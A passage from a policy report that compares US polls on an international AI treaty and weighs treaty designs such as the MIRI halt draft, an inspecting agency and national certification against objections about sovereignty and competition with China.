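These associations come from a single survey, and an unmeasured trait such as party could explain them. Sargent and colleagues did not report results by party or include party in their model. Still, their findings suggest how a party gap would arise. America's New Majority Project found that 47% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats thought Chinese leadership in AI was a greater danger to American safety than rapid development at home. If Republicans worry more about China, and people who worry about China prefer American institutions, then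 a choice between national and international control should divide the parties.

The Fox poll offered roughly that choice. The two studies are compatible because the RAND result covers all adults, including many who named no institution, while nearly everyone in the Fox poll chose one side or the other.

### Why the answers differ

A change in opinion between the surveys can explain little of the difference in Republican support. Fox finished interviewing on 18 May 2026, and the Maryland researchers began surveying competitive states and districts nine days later. At least 63% of Republicans in each of those places supported a treaty, while about 40% of Republicans in the Fox poll supported coordination.

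The samples also differed, since Fox's was random and the Maryland researchers used an opt-in panel. Errors from the panel might account for several points. But support in the Fox poll was nearly 40 points lower among Republicans and a little over 20 points lower among Democrats than in the national Maryland survey three months earlier. Most of that difference probably comes from the questions.

The most likely cause is the alternative that Fox offered. The Maryland voters could only support or oppose one proposal, while Fox respondents chose between coordination and acting independently. Acting independently sounds like a policy with its own merits, and also like the foreign policy of a Republican president who campaigned on "America First". A Republican who is content with a treaty when it is the only proposal might well prefer national independence when a pollster offers it.

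If 78% of Republicans favour a treaty and 60% would rather the country act independently, at least 38% hold both views. Some of them may want the US to write its own rules for ordinary AI products but still accept a treaty on the most powerful systems, and others may have no settled view.

The AI Policy Institute's survey comes closest to testing how much the alternative matters. Voters preferred a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's by 63% to 17% when the alternative was no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Support for a ban on local data centres, worded identically in both questions, fell less, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative was data centres with safety rules. The 26-point difference between the Maryland and Fox totals falls between these drops of 42 and 19 points.

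The party gap in that survey also depended on the options offered. When the only alternative was data centres with no AI rules, 63% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans chose the ban, a gap of 14 points. When the institute asked respondents to choose between regulated and unregulated data centres, 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans chose regulated ones. None of these questions was about foreign policy, so they show only that the alternative offered can change support by this much.

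Making people choose between options lowered support for federal oversight only when the alternative was attractive. In the institute's five forced-choice questions, 62% to 78% chose oversight, compared with 59% to 71% who supported it in the three questions about a single proposal.

People without an opinion also complicate the comparison. The two answers in the Fox poll add up to 100%, but 19% of the institute's respondents neither supported nor opposed coordinating with allies. If all of them had opposed it, the institute's result would have been 55% to 45%, not far from Fox's. If they had split in the same proportions as the other respondents, it would have been 68% to 32%. The total therefore depends heavily on people with no firm view, and neither survey shows which side they would take in a public debate.

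Agreement bias, the tendency of some respondents to approve of whatever a pollster proposes, probably raised the Maryland result a little, but it cannot explain most of the 26-point difference. If respondents who say yes to any proposal split evenly when they must choose between two policies, switching from a forced choice to a yes-or-no question raises support by half their share of the sample. They would have to make up 52% of the sample to produce the whole difference, and the Maryland voters were plainly more discriminating than that when they judged the arguments. Agreement bias also narrows the party gap, as careless answers do, but if one respondent in ten always said yes, the gap would shrink only from 20 points to 18.

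The briefing's effect is harder to assess because the Maryland researchers did not ask for opinions before it. America's New Majority Project did ask the same people twice, though on a different subject. At first, 19% preferred policies to let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, and 66% preferred limits. After the pollsters raised the threat of China becoming the leader in AI, 33% preferred speed and 50% preferred limits. One-sided information can evidently move answers by about 15 points. However, the poll had no comparison group that answered twice without the information, and some respondents may have changed their answer because the pollsters seemed to expect it.

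The Maryland briefing presented both sides but may still have raised support. Hearing about foreign rivals does not necessarily divide voters by party. In the 2025 survey by the Program for Public Consultation, majorities of 60% to 64% found the arguments against the weapons treaty convincing, including the argument that it would give enemies the upper hand, yet final support for the treaty differed by only 2 points between the parties.

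The choice between "treaty" and "coordinate" might matter as well. Voters may like that a treaty binds other countries, while "coordinate" may suggest waiting for foreign governments before acting. Still, one would expect people wary of foreign commitments to prefer coordination, because a treaty binds the United States and coordination need not. Nobody appears to have tested this by randomly assigning each word to half of a sample. Nobody appears to have tested "allies" against "other countries" this way either, though that difference may be why the AI Policy Institute found a narrower gap than Fox. The institute's 6-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the difference between the two surveys is barely larger than chance would produce.

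Describing particular dangers could raise support too. The Maryland voters read about loss of control, hacking and attacks on power grids, and the YouGov question mentioned nuclear risk and bioterrorism. The Fox question, as reported, mentioned no danger. In the RAND data, people who cared more about monitoring AI were more likely to choose a multinational partnership, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. But people can take the danger seriously without agreeing on what to give up to reduce it. In a Politico poll in September 2026, 63% of Americans said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries, according to Goddard's summary in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026).

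### Trust in China and the wish to stay ahead

YouGov found far more Republican support than Fox did, even though YouGov's questions named China and Fox's, as far as Balara's account shows, did not. This suggests that merely mentioning China does not turn Republicans against cooperation. Their support probably depends more on whether the question presents China as a partner in reducing a shared danger or as the country that benefits when America holds back.

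YouGov's two options were also unequal, because one combined responsible management of AI with cooperation to reduce its risks, and the other was speed. A respondent who cared only about responsible management also had to choose cooperation with China. Even so, only 34% of respondents said that the United States should treat China as a rival in AI development. The share was 46% among those aged 65 and over and 15% among those under 30.

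When the question sets safety against competition with China, most surveys still find a majority for safety:

- In December 2025 Fox asked voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that eight in ten chose the careful approach, with majorities in every group.
- In April 2026 a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the lead in AI might pass to China, as Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it.
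- In September 2026 two-thirds of voters put safe use ahead of competition with China, according to Stagwell's *September Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026).

The Politico result differs from these. Its question directly mentioned slowing down and potentially falling behind, but the April question also stated that potential loss, and a majority still supported stricter rules. The available results do not explain the difference.

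None of these questions offers the option of China slowing down too, as it would under a treaty. A voter who rejects a slowdown at home because China would overtake the United States might support one that applied to both countries. In the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll, which came closer, 50% favoured using America's lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and testing requirements, compared with 23% for building as fast as possible to outpace China. But that option describes pressure from the leading country more than an agreement between equals.

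The main obstacle to support for such an agreement is doubt that China would keep it. In the America's New Majority Project survey, 74% of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with a possible international agreement to limit AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Only 4% trusted it a great deal. Naming the Chinese Communist Party rather than China may have increased distrust, and the survey is several years old, but even a much lower figure would leave a majority in doubt.

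People can distrust China and still favour a treaty. In the America's New Majority Project survey, 82% of Republicans did not trust China to comply, and in the Maryland survey, 71% favoured the treaty. If the two surveys described the same people, at least 53% of Republicans held both views. Governments negotiate inspections largely because they don't trust one another. It is unclear whether voters see it that way, because the Maryland researchers didn't ask about China's compliance and America's New Majority Project reported nothing about inspections.

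More recent polls show a similar mixture of suspicion and interest in cooperation:

- NPR's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which 37% of Americans saw China as a rival and 21% as an adversary. Seven in ten wanted to bar American companies from selling it sensitive technology, but 62% opposed a significant reduction in trade.
- In YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), from the same month, 10% thought that American companies should share AI research with Chinese companies and 53% thought they should not. For medical research, 39% were in favour of sharing. On relations in general, 35% wanted closer ties with China and 15% more distant ones.
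- More than half of the public supported cooperation and engagement with China in September 2026, including a growing number of Republicans, as Kafura (2026), in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*, found.

The Maryland proposal would require members to disclose information about their large-scale AI programs, which treaty opponents could describe as handing American research to China. Disclosure to an inspector is much narrower than sharing research with a competitor, but the 53% from the research-sharing question suggests that many people would be receptive to the charge.

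Many Americans, especially Republicans, think it is important for the United States to stay ahead in AI. The Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of adults considered it extremely or very important for the country to lead the world in AI development, 34% somewhat important and 22% not too or not at all important. Among Republicans and Republican leaners, 54% gave one of the top two answers, compared with 34% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. In an October 2026 Associated Press-NORC poll, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, slightly under half called competing with countries such as China extremely or very important, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. Republicans again gave competition more weight.

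The RAND respondents seemed keener on leadership than Pew's, with 72% rating its importance 6 or higher out of 10. But Pew offered labelled answers instead of a ten-point scale, and 77% of its respondents called leadership at least somewhat important. The two surveys may therefore reflect much the same opinion.

The age group most eager to lead in AI does not appear to be the most opposed to working with others. In the Pew survey, 56% of Americans aged 65 and over thought leading in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. In the Fox poll, the oldest voters favoured coordination by 54% to 45%, while voters under 30 were divided 49% to 50%, though the 5-point difference in support is within sampling error. Among Republicans, attachment to national independence may affect views on coordination separately from the wish to lead.

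Pew found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, while 12% thought the United States was. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say China was ahead (43% to 30%). This could add to the party gap, because someone who believes China leads has less reason to fear that an agreement would give up an American advantage. No pollster seems to have tested this explanation either.

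### Why polls on domestic regulation cannot stand in for a treaty

Polls on slowing, pausing or regulating AI at home are much more common than polls on a treaty, and they show concern among both Democrats and Republicans. In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill, which would ban superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported the bill, including 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it.

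The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in late September, found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

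Democrats and Republicans agree more about controlling AI than about whether it is developing too fast. The AI Policy Institute found that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. A treaty that guaranteed AI systems could be shut down might therefore divide the parties less than one that limited the pace of development. The Maryland proposal was the first kind, which may partly explain its narrow party gap.

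People who support domestic AI rules may still oppose a treaty. A domestic law binds American companies and Congress can change it, while a treaty commits the country to other governments, and the Maryland version would admit foreign inspectors. In the Fox poll, 77% of Republicans put public protection ahead of innovation, but six in ten Republicans still wanted the United States to act independently.

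Counting supporters of domestic regulation could understate support for a treaty as well as overstate it. Some people who oppose a pause at home because they expect China to continue might favour an agreement under which both countries paused.

### A survey that would settle the matter

The Fox and Maryland surveys differ in too many ways to isolate a cause by comparing their totals. Pollsters could do so by randomly assigning different versions of the question to people in a single sample, ideally one drawn at random from the voter file.

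Half the respondents would say whether they favour or oppose an international agreement, and the other half would choose between the agreement and acting independently. Half would read a balanced briefing first. The proposal would be called a "binding treaty" in half the versions and "coordination" in the other half. A third of the respondents would read that China would join and accept inspections, a third would read that it would stay out, and the rest would read nothing about China. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 versions. Because the pollsters would vary each feature independently, they could use all the respondents to measure the effect of each one.

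The sample would have to be large, since the quantity of interest is a change in the party gap, which depends on four separate percentages. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change between two versions of a feature, with support near 60%, the number of people needed from each party for each version is about

2.8² × 4 × 0.24 / 0.10² = 753.

The three versions of the China question would then require about 2,260 people from each party. If the two parties, including leaners, make up 85% of registered voters, the whole sample would need about 5,300 people. It would need about 9,400 if uneven weights widened the margins of error by a third. Such a survey would be expensive but feasible, since the Maryland researchers surveyed more than twice as many people in the summer of 2026.

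The pollsters should also ask everyone, at the end, whether they would accept foreign inspectors in American data centres and whether they would still support the agreement if China were caught cheating. A few weeks later, they could ask the same people the other form of the main question to count how many Republicans both favour a treaty and prefer independence. If those Republicans still supported the treaty when told that the alternative was acting alone, the Maryland majority would look firm. If most of them switched, the Fox result would better indicate how Republicans would respond once opponents began campaigning.

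## The case for a binding treaty and the designs proposed

People who want a binding treaty on AI argue that a dangerous system could harm people far beyond its developer's country, and that no government or company can safely slow down while its rivals carry on. They add that states already accept international inspection of other dangerous technologies. In the survey, Maryland voters read the first two claims as part of the argument for the treaty. Treaty supporters disagree about what a treaty should contain, and most of their proposals differ from the one in the survey.

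### The argument from cross-border harm

GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* argues that many of AI's risks are inherently international, because the harm can spill across borders and AI supply chains span many countries. A criminal in one country can use AI to attack a hospital's computers in another. A pathogen designed with AI's help would spread wherever people travel. A government can regulate only the developers within its reach, so a country with strict rules could still be harmed by AI developed under another country's lax ones.

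A stronger version of the argument concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that such a system could permanently disempower humanity, which would plausibly lead to extinction. On this view, a single project endangers every country, so a treaty that left out even one capable developer would fail.

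The milder claim is hard to dispute, though it does not settle whether a treaty is the best response. The stronger one depends on how likely catastrophe is, which experts disagree about widely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents did not put the chance that high. Scher and colleagues argue that even 10% is unacceptable, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries guard against dangers hundreds of times less likely. Someone who put the chance at one in a million could accept the rest of their reasoning and still think a treaty was not worth its drawbacks.

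The claim that nobody can slow down alone rests on rough estimates. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but no one else did, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates date from 2025 and are for the time needed to reach the leaders' current level, not to build superintelligence. A country with a longer lead could pause alone for longer before others caught up.

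How strongly a country is tempted to cheat on a joint pause depends on what its leaders expect to win. Suppose one country keeps to the agreement and the other secretly races ahead. The cheat gains an advantage worth V with probability 1 − p, and suffers a catastrophe that costs it L with probability p. Cheating pays if

(1 − p)V > pL, or V/L > p/(1 − p).

If cheating has a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, it is worthwhile when the advantage gained would be more than a ninth as large as the harm from the catastrophe. If the chance is 50%, the advantage must be larger than the harm. Leaders who think the danger is high therefore mainly need assurance that others are holding back, while leaders who expect to win safely also need the threat of a penalty. Scher and colleagues regard the race as one that everybody loses, but they include penalties in their proposal because some governments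 may disagree.

Companies might coordinate voluntarily instead of under a treaty. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, an article from the National University of Singapore, accepts that voluntary commitments have a role but argues that a few dominant firms cannot define the public interest for everyone else.

Arms control offers precedents for an AI treaty, though they prove less than treaty supporters sometimes suggest. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. States have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention and verifiably destroyed most of them. Scher and colleagues, who give these figures, caution that such precedents show governments can agree to these measures but don't show that the measures will work for AI. Most experts credit the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with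 limiting the number of nuclear powers, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving.

### The three proposals behind the survey question

The Maryland researchers based their treaty on three sources' suggestions from 2023. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, a post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deployed the systems. Companies could first adopt parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could follow.

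OpenAI also wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up a joint project, or everyone could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. OpenAI wanted no licences or audits below the threshold. It thought trying to stop superintelligence would be risky and difficult, because the cost of building it falls each year, the number of developers keeps growing, and a ban would require something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail.

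Marcus and Reuel (2023) proposed a looser arrangement in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, an article for The Economist. Their agency would be a neutral non-profit supported by governments, companies, universities and the public. It would bring experts together to develop policy and technical tools, for example to measure how much misinformation AI produces or to audit chatbots for bias in hiring. Marcus and Reuel mentioned as models the IAEA, which has inspection rights, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose members write their own laws with its advice, but did not choose between them. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, attacked even this proposal in *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*.

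The third source was UN Secretary-General Guterres. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, delivered in July 2023, he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN body to help countries benefit from AI, reduce its risks, and administer any monitoring they agreed on. His models were the IAEA, ICAO and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research but does not conduct inspections. He also said that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world almost without trace, and that private companies lead the field to an unusual degree. The Maryland researchers' argument against the treaty included much the same point about private companies. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil doubts that a single agency could handle such varied problems for a divided UN membership.

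None of the three sources asked for a treaty on large-scale AI as such, though Guterres asked for a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons. An agency with a right to inspect would still need a treaty in practice, because states would have to consent to foreign inspectors. Voters therefore judged a firmer proposal than Marcus and Reuel's or Guterres's, and one close to OpenAI's.

### Later calls, for a treaty or for coordination

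Two widely signed statements on AI do not specify how governments should act, though they are often taken as support for a treaty. Hundreds of prominent people signed the first in 2023. It asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority like pandemics and nuclear war, which governments could do without a treaty. Tens of thousands of people signed the second in late 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely. A worldwide prohibition would almost certainly need a treaty.

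In 2026 some calls came from within the AI industry. Employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July. In September *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed itself only to the outside evaluators, which companies can arrange without a treaty. Global cooperation could mean a treaty or regular talks between governments. Amodei and Altman briefed the UN Security Council later that month, the Associated Press reported.

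### Common safety standards and an inspecting agency

Under the Maryland treaty's design, development continues and an agency checks it. OpenAI's version has the same structure, but its agency could also restrict deployment. OpenAI left the threshold and the membership open.

*Redlining the robots*, an article in the Australian science magazine *Cosmos*, adds prohibitions on weaponised AI and on AI that nobody could contain. To give countries a reason to join, it also proposes that the United States, China and other countries with advanced AI share some of the technology, as nuclear powers agreed to share the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

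This design works only if inspectors can tell a safe system from a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues doubt that they can. They argue that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to make very advanced AI reliably pursue human aims. This is their main reason for wanting a halt instead. Someone who expects safety testing to keep pace with AI would have little reason to accept the much larger burdens of a halt.

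### A halt above a compute threshold

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI believes that anyone who builds superhuman AI with present methods will most likely cause a catastrophe (*Summary*, 2026). After members of both houses of Congress, among others, asked MIRI for concrete proposals, its researchers wrote an earlier version of their draft, which they called a treaty (*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*). They called the November 2025 version an agreement, though it would still be a treaty in international law.

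The draft has 15 articles. Article I commits members not to build superintelligence, to prevent anyone in their territory from building it, and to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that capability, so the draft regulates compute, chips and research. Members would also treat unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, without having to prove the developer's intent.

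Article III creates an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, and a technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. The Council acts only by consensus, and either country can veto the technical body's decisions. In urgent cases, the technical body's director-general can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

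Article IV sets the limits on training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer reports code and data in advance, uses only listed methods, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, as further training of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

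The prohibition starts at a tenth of the compute at which EU regulators presume a model poses a systemic risk. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the 50 to 100 other models that had passed the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models. The technical body could also make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and set them low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system.

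Articles V to VII deal with chips. Within 120 days, members would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into facilities declared to the technical body. The H100 is a leading Nvidia chip of the 2023 generation, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. The technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its operator would have to switch it off.

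The limit of 16 chips follows from the training thresholds. At the fairly optimistic speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At a more typical 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, reaching the same totals would take 18 days and nearly five years. The owner of a small, unmonitored cluster could therefore cross the reporting threshold, but a prohibited training run would be impractically slow.

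Limits on compute would not hold for long by themselves, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 after

ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1 years,

and 10^22, below which nobody has to report anything, after 6.3 years. Articles VIII and IX therefore restrict research on more efficient or more capable general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Each member would need an agency to explain the limits to researchers and penalise those who broke them. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in selected organisations.

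The research restrictions are probably the hardest part of the draft to defend to an American audience, and Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But if progress continued at the estimated rate, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers to get the same assurance.

Under Article X, members would share intelligence, protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. A member could also request an inspection of a suspected site, and the host country would have to give access within 24 hours of the Council's approval. Since the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly compensates by relying on each country's own intelligence agencies, which would receive everything the technical body learned.

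Article XI would give a member five days to answer another member's concerns about its conduct. If diplomacy and sanctions failed, Article XII would allow members to sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware, by military force if necessary, in any country where there was credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. They would have to state publicly what they were attacking and when they would stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

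The last three articles cover changes to the agreement and withdrawal from it. Article XIII lets the technical body test new models to see whether the thresholds are still low enough. Article XIV lets the Council amend the agreement by consensus, without a vote by other members, and provides for a review conference every three years. Article XV lets a country leave with a year's notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence.

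The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once safety researchers have a record of success over several years and broadly agree on their methods, and governments have strong controls on misuse. Commenters on *New report*, a post about the draft on the forum LessWrong, disputed how long a halt was needed and whether the draft had an exit plan at all. Scher and colleagues published the proposal again in July 2026, in the proceedings of an AI safety conference, and still saw no political will to adopt it.

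### International certification of national rules

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Each country would license AI developers and hold them liable for harm under its own laws, and the organization would check whether those laws and the country's regulators met international standards. The model comes from civil aviation and shipping, where international bodies set standards and national authorities apply them to airlines and shipowners.

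Trade would give countries a reason to seek certification. Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. If a carmaker in a certified country bought its driving software from a company in an uncertified country, other members could refuse the cars. The carmaker would then have a reason to change supplier, and the software company would have a reason to press its own government to join. A country that wanted AI mainly for its army, or exported little, would face much less pressure.

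The proposal covers civilian AI but not systems that governments build for purposes such as defence and intelligence. Its import rule depends on where an AI product comes from, not on how much compute its developer used. It would require fewer foreign inspectors in private data centres than the Maryland treaty, because the international body would mostly examine governments. That might answer the sovereignty argument that the Maryland voters read, though the inspectors would depend heavily on what national regulators told them.

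### A framework convention with later protocols

Governments can also begin with a short treaty that sets general duties and requires members to meet regularly, then negotiate stricter rules later as separate protocols. They did this to protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to cooperate but did not limit any chemical. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 then set a timetable for cuts, which Congress later wrote into American law by amending the Clean Air Act.

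Proposals for a framework convention on AI seem to be less developed than the MIRI draft. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty" but also cites a paper by Maas on the prospects for a framework convention. Such a convention might at first require members only to report serious incidents and attend a yearly conference. A first protocol could add common safety tests, and a second could set a compute threshold with inspections. The Council of Europe's AI convention already has roughly the form of a framework convention, but its members have not used it for large-scale AI.

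More countries would probably join a convention that imposes few obligations at first. But they could refuse every later protocol, and in the United States each protocol with substantial new obligations would probably need separate approval from the Senate or Congress.

### A US–China agreement that others join

The MIRI draft is also the most detailed version of this design. It starts with the United States and China because most of the leading AI development happens there and few other countries could resist pressure from both. Other countries would join partly to keep access to AI chips, and would accept rules over which the two founders had the final say. Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, would need a special arrangement. It already has one for its nuclear facilities, which the IAEA inspects even though Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

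Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario for reaching an agreement in stages. The two presidents would first issue a joint declaration that included a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or election systems. Their governments would then set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems each year, and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them only in the third stage, and bring the full agreement into force in the fourth.

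An American president could probably carry out most of the first two stages through declarations and executive agreements. The third and fourth stages would commit the United States to shutting down research and admitting Chinese inspectors, which would very likely require the approval of Congress or the Senate.

### Which of these designs Americans have been asked about

The Maryland researchers asked about common safety standards and an agency to carry out inspections, so their result is weak evidence of whether voters would support a halt. Voters read nothing about prohibiting large training runs, restricting research, giving China a veto or bombing data centres.

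The closest evidence on support for a halt comes from questions about American policy. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey, support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI was far lower when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Many people who favour the Maryland treaty would probably choose it over the MIRI draft if a poll offered both. Republicans might be especially reluctant to support the MIRI draft, because they value the American lead in AI more than Democrats do, and the draft accepts that it would give up that lead.

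Pollsters have asked about US–China cooperation but not about the terms of an agreement. No pollster seems to have asked about international certification or import bans.

Apparently no one has asked the public about a framework convention. A short convention would be one way to start the work on a treaty that the Maryland voters endorsed, but it would not at first include the inspections they had read about. It is unknown how many of them would still support a convention without inspections.

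## The case against a binding treaty and for narrower cooperation

Opponents of a binding AI treaty fear that it would let foreign inspectors into American companies, help China, slow a useful technology, or concentrate power in an agency and the leading AI firms. The Trump administration shares several of these objections and has instead agreed with China on talks and a channel for reporting incidents, neither of which needs the Senate's consent.

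### Foreign inspectors in private companies

Almost 58% of the Maryland voters found the sovereignty argument convincing, and the White House makes a stronger version of it. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in September 2026 that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He also rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Such statements reflect a concern about accountability. Americans can vote out a Congress that passes a bad AI law, but they cannot vote out an international agency, and a company that foreign inspectors wrongly accuse may be unable to challenge the accusation in court.

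Treaty supporters can reply that a country uses its sovereignty when it joins a treaty and can normally leave. They can also point out that the United States already admits international inspectors to private plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. The convention covers ordinary industry because many weapon ingredients have peaceful uses. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks and dyes, for example, but one chemical step turns it into mustard gas.

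Companies that handle more than set quantities of listed chemicals report them to their own government, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. OPCW inspectors visit some of the plants to check that the declarations are accurate and nobody is making a weapon. For chemicals like thiodiglycol, they give at least 48 hours' notice and normally stay no more than 96 hours. For high-volume chemicals such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics, they give 120 hours' notice and stay about a day. In a normal year the OPCW carries out around 240 industrial inspections among roughly 5,000 eligible plants. That averages about one visit per plant every 20 years, though inspectors return much more often to the riskiest sites.

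Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member's territory. The host can shield unrelated secrets but cannot simply refuse. No member is known to have used this right.

Congress added safeguards when it wrote the convention into American law. If a company refuses entry, officials need a search warrant. Samples may not leave the country, and the president can refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. So lawmakers can reconcile foreign inspection with the Constitution, but inspections would reveal much less if every member country claimed the same exceptions.

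AI would be easier to inspect than chemicals in one respect, because the largest training runs take place at far fewer sites. But trade secrets would be harder to protect. A rival who learns a chemical recipe still has to build a plant, while a finished AI model is a file that fits on a few hard drives, and anyone who copies it has the product. Chemical inspectors look for weapons, which hardly any legitimate company wants to make, whereas AI inspectors would judge a company's main product and, under the Maryland proposal, help fix its faults. The Chemical Weapons Convention is therefore good evidence that foreign inspectors can lawfully enter American companies, but much weaker evidence that AI companies could admit them without losing valuable secrets.

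### Losing ground to China

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the administration's AI talks with China, argued on 20 November that American laboratories must keep their technological lead. He said this lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Donald Trump said the same day that "whoever wins SI wins", using the administration's new term for all AI, "super intelligence".

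A treaty that included China would restrict Chinese developers as well as American ones. Suppose American developers are six months ahead, and safety checks add two months to each generation of models before work on the next can begin. The lead would disappear after three generations if only American companies underwent the checks, but it would stay at six months if Chinese companies did too. A limit on training compute would shrink the lead even if it applied to both countries, because the leader would reach it first and have to wait while the follower caught up. The competition objection is therefore much stronger against the halt that Scher and colleagues propose than against the safety standards in the Maryland survey.

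The same rules might still constrain American companies more than Chinese ones. An American company that cheated would risk exposure by its employees, reporters and courts, while a Chinese company cheating with its government's help would have less to fear from all three. This is a reason for the distrust of China that most Americans express in polls. Treaty supporters answer that China would not be bound at all without a treaty, and that having to hide training runs from inspectors would usually slow a government's progress. How much it would slow progress depends on how well inspectors can detect hidden computing, and experts disagree about that.

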